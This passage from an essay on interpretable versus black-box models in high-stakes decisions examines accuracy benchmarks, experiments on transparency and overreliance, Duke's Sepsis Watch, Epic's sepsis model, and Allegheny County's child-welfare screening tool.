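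Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid black-box models when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black-box model to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

### The dispute over accuracy

Images and text are the hardest cases for Rudin's argument. A curve for the brightness of one pixel in an X-ray would mean nothing to a doctor. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into such models without losing accuracy. The pneumonia model didn't have to interpret pixels because its inputs included findings such as "lung collapse", which someone had already read from the X-ray. Doctors could see how the model used those findings, but not how they had been read from the image.

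For data in tables, the evidence has shifted since 2018. *TabArena* (2025) is a benchmark that ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess in which a 400-point lead means about ten expected wins for every loss. Its interpretable entries include the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a current version of Caruana's method. In 2025 the EBM scored 1,292 and the best single model 1,569. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, report more recent ratings across 51 datasets:

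| Model | Elo |
|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, the highest-rated model | 1,957 |
| LightGBM, boosted decision trees | 1,411 |
| EBM | 1,254 |
| Random forest | 1,173 |
| Linear model | 988 |

Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained on a very large number of tables that can make predictions for a new one without retraining. On these ratings, it would beat the EBM on about 98 datasets out of 100, and LightGBM would beat the EBM on about 71.

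Elo ratings are based on how often a model wins, not by how much, so a hospital that chose the EBM might lose a lot of accuracy or hardly any. In *XNNTab* (2025), the loss of accuracy from using a simpler model varied widely between datasets. On a measure that runs from 0 to 1, logistic regression scored 0.701 on one dataset, close to the 0.716 of boosted trees. On another, it scored 0.358 and boosted trees scored 0.974. An additive model with curves is more flexible than logistic regression and would probably lose less.

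Other recent work is more favorable to interpretable models. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, cite an earlier comparison of additive models as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Their own benchmark covers 216 datasets but compares interpretable methods only with one another. EBMs were among the best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at classification, such as predicting whether a patient will live or die. Researchers are also trying to combine the two approaches. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that produces the curves of an additive model.

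Rudin's narrower claim still holds, because interpretability does not always reduce accuracy, and on some datasets the loss is tiny. But the best black-box models are now more accurate so often that nobody should assume an interpretable model will match them. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicted that if deployers had to prove that no interpretable model was similarly accurate, they would rarely, if ever, use black-box models for high-stakes decisions. Deployers could probably prove this more often today, depending on what counts as "similarly". Rudin's weaker proposal has held up better, because it would make a hospital measure the difference in accuracy on its own patients.

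When many different models predict about equally well, it is more likely that one of them is readable, which supports Rudin's argument. But the models may base their predictions on different factors. COMPAS and the three-rule list have similar overall error rates, yet they can produce different predictions for the same defendant. A judge who reads the list knows exactly why it predicts an arrest, but still needs a reason to rely on it when an equally accurate model predicts no arrest.

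### What people do with a readable model

People say they prefer interpretable models. *In AI We Trust* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) had 320 people rate descriptions of AI-assisted decisions about meal plans and prison sentences. They gave higher trust ratings when the description said the model was interpretable, but none of them used a model.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested what people do with one. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The first experiment had 1,250 participants and used apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Four groups saw a model with either two or eight features, and either saw its workings or did not. A fifth group had no model. The two-feature model was a simple formula:

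price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The four groups that had a model saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed. After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 more, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Participants would have done better by following the predictions more closely, since the model was more accurate than they were.

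The last apartment tested whether people would notice a large error. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the model's formula put its price at about $1.5 million, of which $1.05 million came from the bathrooms. Transparency increased overreliance, as people who could see the model's workings stayed closer to this inflated figure than people who could not (p = 0.003). A second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices a tenth as high, produced the same result.

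In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all 12 apartment prices before they knew there would be a model. Seeing the model's workings no longer made them worse at correcting its errors. This resembles the version of ONCOCIN in which doctors entered their own treatment plan first. In the fourth experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The disadvantage of seeing the workings disappeared for them but remained for the others. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself.

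The participants were laypeople earning a flat fee, and the experiments used one kind of model for one task. A doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous may be harder to distract. Still, the researchers had found the flaw by reading the formula, and predicted from it that extra bathrooms would produce absurd prices. They had time to study the model as a whole, while the participants were judging one apartment after another. Researchers also found the asthma rule while examining a model before anyone used it. Readable models may therefore help the people who approve a system more than those who use it case by case.

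### Whose judgement is the edited curve?

Caruana (2017) argued in a talk that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before anyone uses it on patients. Editing goes further than MYCIN's explanations, which let doctors question a rule but not change it. Editing also resembles Zeiser's proposal to narrow the attributability gap by letting users customise a tool's values.

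Much of the asthma edit, however, corrects a factual error, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous whatever the clinician values. The main value judgement is how much risk of death justifies a hospital bed. That judgement is made in setting the cut-off for admission, which appears on none of the curves. A cautious clinician might add extra points for asthma to make sure that these patients are admitted. The score would then mix likelihood with the importance of avoiding a death, as MYCIN's certainty factors did, and would mislead a colleague who read "43%" as a probability.

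The person who edits the model is also unlikely to be the one who uses it. If a committee of specialists redraws the asthma term, the model reflects their judgement. A doctor on the ward can adopt that judgement only by knowing about the change and agreeing with the reason for it, so the hospital would need to record who made each edit and why, and show this beside the curve. Otherwise the doctor can see what the model does with asthma but not why, like a MYCIN user reading the tetracycline rule. Letting each doctor edit a personal copy would make the score reflect that doctor's judgement more closely, but two doctors could then get different risk scores for the same patient, and the hospital would have tested neither version.

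## Sepsis Watch: a hospital that used a black box without explanations

In November 2018, the emergency department at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using Sepsis Watch, a decision-support system built around a deep-learning model (a neural network with many layers) that gives no reasons for its scores. The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s, by contrast, had decided against using their neural networks on patients because doctors could not interpret them.

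Sepsis is an abnormal inflammatory response to infection that can lead to organ failure, and it is the leading cause of death among hospital inpatients in the United States. About one in five patients admitted to Duke develop it, and about one in ten of those die during their stay, according to *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2020) by Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, who helped build Sepsis Watch. Early treatment can save lives, but doctors have no standard way to diagnose sepsis, and specialists who review the same cases often disagree.

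### From score to phone call

The developers trained the model on about 42,000 hospital stays. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* lists its inputs, including demographic details, earlier illnesses, laboratory results, vital signs and drugs given during the stay. Staff take measurements at irregular times, so one part of the model, a Gaussian process, estimates the values in between and how uncertain those estimates are. A recurrent neural network, a type suited to sequences, then turns the patient's history so far into a score that estimates how likely the patient is to meet the hospital's criteria for sepsis within the next four hours.

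An earlier alert system at Duke produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. To avoid this, the Sepsis Watch team put a nurse between the model and the doctor. The software recalculates every patient's score each hour and shows anyone above 60% as a red card on an iPad. Every five minutes it also checks which patients already meet the sepsis criteria and shows them as black cards. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team phones the emergency doctor, who never sees the app, about each red or black card. The nurse is not allowed to diagnose sepsis, but if the doctor agrees that the patient needs treatment for it, the nurse tracks the treatment in the app until it is complete.

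At the 60% cut-off, the model's positive predictive value was 20%, meaning that one in five flagged patients had sepsis. A doctor who mistook "above 60%" for a probability would greatly overestimate the patient's risk.

### Why the team left the scores unexplained

Sendak and colleagues give several reasons for using a model without explanations. American regulators judge hospitals on the SEP-1 bundle, a standard set of tests and treatments for sepsis that applies whatever the cause. Doctors do not fully understand how sepsis develops, so it is unclear what a good explanation of a sepsis score would contain. The team thought existing methods for explaining recurrent networks would not let users reliably understand how inputs led to outputs. Doctors also rely on blood tests without knowing exactly how the laboratory produces the results, but they know the tests' error rates, and regulators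 check that the tests are reliable.

The argument from standard treatment is only partly convincing. It shows that a doctor who has diagnosed sepsis can treat it without knowing why the model raised the alarm. But the doctor must first decide whether the patient has sepsis, and the reasons for the score could matter to that decision.

The comparison with blood tests is also imperfect. A lactate test measures one named substance, and a doctor can combine the result with other findings, but a Sepsis Watch score already draws on most of the patient's record. If the doctor has noticed a fast heart rate and the nurse then phones about a red card, the doctor cannot tell whether the score is new evidence or the same heart rate counted again.

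### What stood in for explanation

Front-line doctors proposed the project in 2016 and defined the problem. They believed that most failures in sepsis care came from poor follow-up rather than missed diagnoses, so most of the software's functions track whether staff have completed the dozens of steps due in the first six hours. Clinicians also specified the model's inputs and reviewed patients' charts to set the cut-off for a red card. Setting it meant deciding how many false alarms to accept for an earlier diagnosis, which is the system's most obvious value judgement. Zeiser's attributability gap is narrower here than with a bought-in tool because Duke's own clinicians made that judgement, although the doctor who answers the phone may not have been involved.

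The team then tested the model on Duke's patients. Its AUC was 0.88 on patients from 2014 and 2015 whose records were not used in training, and 0.94 on emergency visits in 2018. The model ran silently for three months before the launch, and its first users were four clinical experts who had helped design it.

For everyone else, the team wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet based on prescription drug labels. It describes what the model predicts and how well it did in tests. It tells clinicians to use the model to pick out patients for further assessment, but not to make a diagnosis. They should not use it in intensive care, where nobody had tested it, and should stop using it if staff raise concerns or its performance deteriorates. The sheet also says that the model "is not interpretable" and that it gives no reasons for high scores.

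A committee of doctors, nurses and managers met monthly to review problems and change the workflow. After two months, the team released a new interface in response to users' comments. An outside board monitored safety, and the clinicians discussed switching the system off if care did not improve. These bodies resemble the forums in Bovens's definition of accountability, since they could question the developers and act on the answers. But Sendak and colleagues say they were concerned with holding designers to account, not individual clinicians. A doctor who dismissed a red card would still have to defend that decision.

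To make up for the missing reasons, the nurses began reading the patient's chart before phoning, because they expected the doctor to ask questions. The designers had not planned this step, which one interviewee called "due diligence". Sendak and colleagues concluded that clinical decisions need explanations but model outputs do not, and that getting from a model output to a clinical decision takes a lot of work.

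This work justifies examining the patient but doesn't explain the model's score. The nurse may tell the doctor about a fever when the model was responding to something else, and the fever can still be a good reason to examine the patient. The method fails when the chart looks unremarkable, because the nurse can then offer only the score and the knowledge that one red card in five is right. Yet an early warning could be most useful in these cases, since the team promoted the model partly for its ability to detect sepsis hours before doctors did.

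### Whether patients did better

The pilot's main measure was how often patients with sepsis received the full SEP-1 bundle. Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis* reports preliminary figures that Duke's programme manager gave at a conference in 2019. Compliance averaged 28% from 2016 until the autumn of 2018, and 63% in the first two quarters with the system. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed Sepsis Watch, also says that compliance with the three-hour part of the bundle doubled.

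The study design cannot show how much of this was due to the predictions. The registration, as MedPath reproduces it, describes a single group of 32,003 emergency patients with no control group. Duke introduced the model together with staff training and nurses who followed up on each step of treatment, and the nurses alone might have raised compliance.

Better compliance also does not mean that fewer patients died. Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, studied 117,510 patients with suspected sepsis at 114 American hospitals before and after regulators introduced the SEP-1 measure. Combined deaths and discharges to hospice did not change. HIMSS, a health technology organisation, credits Sepsis Watch with a 31% fall in Duke's sepsis mortality, but it gives no study design and makes the claim on a page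 promoting its own scheme for assessing hospitals.

There is better evidence that the model predicts well outside Duke. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) ran it on the records of 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio. Its AUC was between 0.91 and 0.96, but averaged over different levels of sensitivity, only about 18% to 25% of its alarms would have been correct. Several of these researchers had a stake in the result. Their preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* (2024), discloses that they had written software licensed to Cohere Med, which licensed the model in 2019. The study was also retrospective, so no doctor acted on the scores. STAT News' article on the project, *This Ohio Health System Tested an AI Tool to Predict Sepsis* (2025), noted how hard it is for a community health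 system to prove that early alerts change doctors' decisions.

In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, the developers of a different deep-learning system, COMPOSER, compared in-hospital sepsis death rates before and after two emergency departments introduced it. The rate fell by 1.9 percentage points. This was also a before-and-after study, but the nurses' records suggest how the system could have helped, since patients received antibiotics sooner when a nurse reported passing the warning to a doctor.

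### The Epic model: what outside tests found

Most hospitals do not build their own sepsis model. Hundreds of them used one from Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. It was a form of logistic regression, and it was opaque more because it was proprietary than because it was complex.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, leaving out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that they measured an AUC of 0.63, while Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts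 were correct.

The two sides had measured different things. Epic defined sepsis by billing codes. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Results elsewhere also varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

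One probable fault was the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert based on the order comes too late to help. Anyone who read the formula could have spotted this, but finding out that the AUC was 0.63 required testing the model on patients.

Epic released a second version in 2022, a more complex model made of many decision trees, which each hospital can adjust using its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The second version did better everywhere:

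| Model | Patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis Watch | Duke emergency visits, 2018 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis Watch | Four Ohio emergency departments, 2020–21 | 0.91–0.96 |
| Epic, version 1 | University of Michigan, 2018–19 | 0.63 |
| Epic, version 1 | Four health systems, 2023–25 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Epic, version 2 | The same four health systems | 0.82–0.92 |

The rows for Sepsis Watch and Epic can't be compared fairly. The researchers used different definitions of sepsis, and Sepsis Watch was tested only on emergency patients, whose sepsis is probably easier to predict than sepsis that develops on a ward.

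A model with a good AUC can also raise many false alarms. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, about 1.8% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis. Wong and colleagues chose a cut-off that caught 60% of them and correctly cleared more than 96% of the other patients. Out of 10,000 patients, 180 would have sepsis, and the model would flag 108 of them along with about 393 of the 9,820 others. Roughly one flag in five would be correct, much as at Duke.

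The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. With those thresholds, a score of 20 would raise an alarm at Michigan but not at Emory. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients, as Duke did with Sepsis Watch before its launch. But in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, more than 100 organisations were still using Epic's first version. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) includes the Epic model among cases where it was unclear who should validate, monitor and correct a clinical system. Duke's developers had answered that question with the motto "You build it, you own it".

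The first version was useful despite its weak predictions. MetroHealth randomly assigned 598 emergency patients with sepsis to normal care or to care in which medical staff and a pharmacist received an alert. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* identifies the model behind the alert as Epic's. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 without it, and patients in the alert group spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under normal care. This is stronger evidence of benefit than Duke has published for its pilot, even though the model was less accurate. Alerting the pharmacist may have helped as much as the prediction.

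### Does a doctor need the system's reasons?

If Baum and colleagues are right, a red card without reasons is least useful when the doctor does not suspect sepsis. In *Explainability for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2020), Amann and colleagues similarly argue that explanations can help resolve disagreements between a doctor and a system, whichever is mistaken.

The philosopher Alex John London has made the best-known case on the other side. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) quote him at length in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of 34 publications arranged as arguments and rebuttals. They found no consensus, and no trend towards one over time.

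London begins, like Babic and colleagues, with treatments that doctors rely on without knowing why they work. London goes further and argues that medical theories are often less reliable than the results of rigorous tests. Less accurate tests lead to avoidable illness and death, so a hospital that chose a less accurate model because it was easier to explain would put its patients at greater risk.

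One rebuttal is that the results of a drug trial carry over to other hospitals better than the results of a model's test. A model for detecting eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many of the images unusable. Epic's first model had a similar problem. Blackman and Veerapen accept this danger but argue that explanations would not remove it, because a wrong answer can come with a plausible explanation. They would rather have developers disclose how they built and tested the model. The sepsis evidence supports them, since local testing exposed the variation between hospitals.

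Another rebuttal is that a doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it works, but knows the reasons for giving it to this patient and can hold back if the patient is unlike the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can compare a patient with a model's training data in the same way. The doctor can do this only if the developer publishes the relevant details, and only for characteristics that somebody thought to list. A doctor could learn from the Sepsis Watch label that nobody had tested the model in intensive care, but no label could cover every unusual combination of illnesses.

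London's critics also argue that accuracy is not enough to improve health, because people do not respond to a system's output as they do to their own judgement. The MetroHealth trial supports this, but it adds little to the case for explanations, because the hospital supplemented the prediction with a second person to act on it rather than with an explanation.

Blackman and Veerapen complain that many defenders of explanation treat unexplained advice as if it were an automated decision, or as if the doctor had nothing else to go on. The distinction matters with Sepsis Watch, because a doctor who doubts a red card can examine the patient, order a lactate test and look again in an hour. The card is a prompt to check the patient rather than to start treatment, and an unnecessary examination is a small loss. The hospital also learns within hours or days whether the patient had sepsis, whereas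 Herbert, the manager in Baum and colleagues' example, may never find out whether he or the system was right. The hospital can therefore build up the kind of track record that Baum and colleagues admit would ease the problem.

Their argument becomes strong again once those checks are done. Suppose the doctor examines the patient and finds nothing, but the card stays red. The chance of sepsis is now presumably below 20%, but the doctor cannot tell how far below. The doctor can safely ignore the card if the model is reacting to an old injury that raises the heart rate, but not if it has picked up a slow change across several blood tests. A faithful explanation would let the doctor distinguish these cases, which the model's average accuracy cannot do. As with Susan's ranking tool, test results can justify adopting the system without settling a disagreement over one case.

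### What clinicians ask for

*Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) draws on ethnographic studies of breast cancer screening and of meetings where specialists plan cancer treatment. Staff in both settings made themselves accountable to one another and to their organisation. The researchers argue that designers overlook this when they treat trust as a matter between one user and one system. The Duke nurses also made themselves accountable to colleagues, since they read the charts to have an answer ready for them.

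In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. For the clinicians, understanding a system meant knowing what to do with its output more than knowing how it worked. They wanted guidance that suited their role and fitted into their existing work, while the experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. Some clinicians learned about a system by experimenting with it, much as Duke's staff trusted the model too much at first and then adjusted.

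The Dutch clinicians largely left trust and accountability to institutions, yet said they had little legal or organisational support when a system was uncertain or wrong. Duke's committee and label provide some of this support. The study interviewed only 16 people, so it cannot show how common these views are, and what clinicians want may not improve their decisions.

### Reliability on similar cases

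In a 2026 experiment with 272 people, participants made better decisions when they could see how an AI system had performed on past cases similar to the current one. Seeing its overall accuracy did not have this effect. Participants who saw the record of similar cases did not report understanding the system any better, so the improvement apparently did not depend on feeling that they understood it.

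A local signal of this kind could help the doctor whose examination finds nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the app showed 50 earlier patients with similar test results and a similar score. If two of them had developed sepsis, the doctor would have good reason to wait, but if 20 had, the doctor would have good reason to repeat the blood tests. The overall figure of 20% would be the same in both cases.

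The signal depends on how the developers define "similar". If they match patients by age and heart rate but ignore a recent operation, the 50 cases may be a poor guide to someone who has just had surgery. Doctors cannot easily see that choice. Patients with rare conditions may have few matches under any definition.

It would still make the doctor more answerable. If a colleague asked why they had ordered more tests for someone who looked well, the doctor could point to what had happened to similar patients, which is a better answer than "the card was red". But they could not say what the model had detected in this patient, or whether the examination had already ruled it out.

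## The Allegheny screening score: child-welfare workers and a number without reasons

When someone in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reports that parents may be neglecting a child, a call screener at the county's child-welfare office recommends whether to investigate. An unnecessary investigation puts a family through home visits and questions to teachers and relatives, while a missed one can leave a child in danger. Since August 2016, screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which calculates a score from 1 to 20 from a family's government records and gives no reasons for it. Screeners rarely learned what happened to the families they assessed, unlike the doctors at Duke, who usually found out within days whether a patient had sepsis.

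### How the score works

State law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse, so the score affects only the remaining reports, which mostly concern neglect. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that screeners could already look up families' records before 2016 but had little guidance on how to use them.

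The tool draws on records about everyone named in the report, including parents, other household members and alleged perpetrators. These records cover earlier child-protection reports, contact with courts, jail and other county services, and the child's birth. The tool does not use race as an input. The current model predicts whether a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. It scores each child in the home, but the screener sees only the highest score.

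The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. It turned both predictions into ranks from 1 to 20 and showed the screener the higher one. A screener could therefore see 19 for a child who ranked 19 for another report but only 12 for removal. Only a removal score of 18 or more made the case a "mandatory screen-in", meaning the county should investigate unless a supervisor approved an override.

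In later versions, a score above 17 produces a "High Risk Protocol" message instead of a number if at least one child is 16 or younger. The county then investigates by default, and a supervisor must still approve any override. Since October 2019, the tool has recommended against investigating when the highest score is 12 or less and every child is older than six. Staff can depart from that recommendation without special approval. For all other reports, the screener sees the number and makes a recommendation, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

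Since late 2018, the model's weights have come from LASSO, a statistical method that fits a weighted sum and drops the less useful factors. Such a model is easier to read than a neural network, although this one has hundreds of possible inputs. The county publishes documents about its design online, but *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the county deliberately tells its own workers little, in case they adjust the data to get the score they want. The tool is opaque to them largely because of this secrecy.

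### When the tool showed the wrong score

After the launch, some database queries wrongly returned zero for parts of a family's history, so workers saw incorrect scores. The county disclosed the fault. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study how workers respond to wrong scores in real cases. It would be unethical to introduce such errors deliberately for an experiment.

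The study compared the score each worker had seen with the score the model gave when rerun on corrected data. The two were usually the same or close. The data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those where workers had no choice or saw no score. A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from the model's output on corrected data, and even that output could be a poor guide to the child's safety.

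Workers did take notice of the tool. They sent about 45% of reports for investigation both before and after the launch, but their choice of reports changed. Of the reports that the model would have marked as mandatory on corrected data, they sent 58% for investigation before the launch and 71% after.

Workers also often overrode the tool. They investigated 66% of the reports that it showed as mandatory, and 57% of those it had marked as mandatory by mistake. They were more likely to override a mistaken flag, but they still accepted most of the mistaken flags.

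Workers were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they referred almost 60% of those that should have scored higher for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigators, who did not see the score, then opened a case for more than half of the families in the first group and 15% in the second. This suggests the workers had good reasons for concern, although the investigators may have relied on some of the same records.

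The workers may not have realised that the scores were wrong, but they could hear the allegation and read the original records, which still contained the correct history. Many had also learned to screen reports before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues could not tell whether people trained with it would do as well.

It is also unclear whether explanations would have helped. If the tool had displayed "previous reports: 0" beside the score, a worker who knew the family's history might have spotted the fault. But workers might also have trusted the displayed data and stopped reading the records. In the apartment-price experiments, seeing the model's workings made people worse at correcting a large error.

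### Guessing at the reasons

Kawakami and colleagues interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors, and watched most of them work. The tool had been in use for about five years, but most interviewees knew little about which records it used or how it weighed them. One screener compared relying on it to "religious faith".

Screeners tried to work out for themselves what drove the scores. They bet on what a family's score would be and discussed surprising results with colleagues. Some ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how much that person changed the score. These comparisons resemble LIME's, but the workers could make only small changes because the tool read from official records.

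Many of the workers' guesses were right. The model gave higher scores to families with many earlier reports and to younger children. But workers also thought that every additional person raised the score, when the number of children had a negative weight. The display may have encouraged this mistake because it showed the highest score in the home, and a larger family has more chances of a high one. One screener said that the allegation made no difference, then saw a score rise after adding allegations of neglect and substance abuse. A supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 when nothing in the data appeared to have changed.

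These guesses affected decisions. If workers thought a high score came from separated parents repeatedly reporting each other, they gave it less weight. A custody dispute may be a good reason to doubt the reports, but if the score came from something else, such as a parent's criminal record, the worker has not considered what raised it. One screener admitted to constantly "assuming" that a single factor explained the score.

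Secrecy did not entirely prevent workers from adjusting the data either. One worker believed that the type of allegation affected the score, and avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when doing so might raise the score unfairly.

Workers wanted to see the main factors behind a score and to test how it would change without them. *Sibyl*, a project that designed explanations for child-welfare screeners, also tried showing them similar past cases, as might help a doctor with a sepsis alert. *Sibyl* (2021) reports that the screeners objected because their training discouraged them from judging one family by another, since doing so could lead to bias or self-fulfilling prophecies. Unlike sepsis, a child's removal is partly the result of the county's own decisions.

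### What the workers knew that the model did not

Workers often overrode the tool because they knew something missing from its data. In one case, a child's father seemed to be raising the score, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative the tool had not taken into account.

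This puts the screeners in a better position than Herbert, the manager in Baum and colleagues' example, who cannot tell whether he or the system has made the mistake. A screener who knows that the father is absent has a specific reason to discount the score, but cannot tell by how much, because they do not know how much his records contributed to it.

Other disagreements were about the tool's purpose. Screeners mainly wanted to know whether a child was safe now, but the model predicted removal from home within two years. The county had chosen the longer period to make screeners consider more than the immediate allegation. Some accepted this aim but did not know how to combine the two judgements, and others thought that distant risks should not decide whether to investigate. Better explanations of individual scores would not settle this disagreement, which is an example of Zeiser's attributability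 gap.

Workers found the score most useful when they were unsure. One said it could help when they suspected they were judging a dirty house by their own cultural standards. But the middle scores, between about 10 and 14, were the hardest to interpret, and workers generally disregarded them.

### Pressure to agree

Some workers followed the tool even when they disagreed with it. The county's analysts discussed the number of overrides at monthly meetings, and workers believed that too many would count against them, though nobody knew what the limit was. One supervisor said that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Workers also had to write an explanation when they overrode a high-risk flag. The designers intended this to make people reflect, but workers found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. Some had received replies that only explained why the score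 was right.

One screener told the researchers that the tool had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched the same screener switch from closing a case to investigating it after seeing a high score. The screener explained, "I have to recommend it", although the score was not high enough to trigger the mandatory rule.

Some of these workers had checked the case, reached a different conclusion and followed the tool anyway, so automation bias does not fully explain this behaviour. More training in spotting errors would not help them. Their decisions also became less attributable to them, because the result no longer expressed their own judgement, and having less choice may have weakened their felt ownership. They had still formally made the decision. With only 13 participants, the study cannot show how often this happened, and De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures show that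 overrides were common in the tool's first 17 months.

### Race and discretion

Critics had feared that the tool would increase racial disparities, since families with more contact with public agencies have longer records. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022), Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child the tool rated high risk and no others. The policy would have produced a much larger gap between Black and white children than the workers did. GroupLens' summary of the study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), quotes one worker's view that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

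The researchers had to repeat their analysis after the county sent them corrected data. The finding about race held up, but their claim that the tool was more accurate than the workers did not. On the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and workers using it for 46.5%. On the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say which was more accurate.

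Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 and found that inequality in workers' decisions fell by about a third after the tool arrived.

| Study | Who decides | Gap between Black and white investigation rates |
|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and colleagues | Workers before the tool | 7.8 points |
| Stapleton and colleagues | Workers with the tool | 7.1 points |
| Stapleton and colleagues | The tool alone (imaginary) | 17.9 points |
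| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Workers before the tool | 10.9 points |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Workers with the tool | 7.6 points |

The studies used different periods, and one counted children while the other counted reports. Rittenhouse and colleagues correctly object that the comparison with the tool alone is purely theoretical, because the county never intended to use the tool without people. Even so, the comparison is compatible with their own result. Workers may have reduced the disparities in the tool's ratings while the tool reduced the disparities in workers' unaided decisions.

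The studies differ more over how much discretion workers should have. Stapleton and colleagues' results support letting workers depart from the score. Rittenhouse and colleagues found the largest effect among the highest-risk reports, where the tool makes investigation the default. They credit that default with limiting human bias. Part of the change seems to have come from investigating more high-risk white families. The share of reports that workers dismissed but that were followed by a child's removal within six months fell by 22% for white families and 11% for Black families.

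This result warrants caution. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to build the tool, still work with the county and disclose interests in a data-analytics company. The overall gap narrowed sharply when the county introduced the tool but later widened again, although the improvement among high-risk reports lasted. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found little change in disparities over a shorter period.

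Better evidence comes from a field experiment with a similar tool in another county. *Better Together* (2025) describes how teams there could consult a score before reaching a unanimous decision. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that the researchers randomised access to the score, and that access reduced both racial disparities and hospital stays for child injuries. Only 4% of the children in that county's system were Black, whereas about half of the reports in Allegheny involved Black children, so the effect on racial disparities may not carry over.

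### The county's defence and its critics

The county's main defence is that the tool helps staff use records they would not have time to read. The county Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says the tool supports professional judgement rather than replacing it. The county also commissioned outside evaluations and an ethical review, which found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. The tool's accuracy is still moderate. *Better Together* cites an internal county report that gives an AUC of 0.72, well below the figures for Sepsis Watch.

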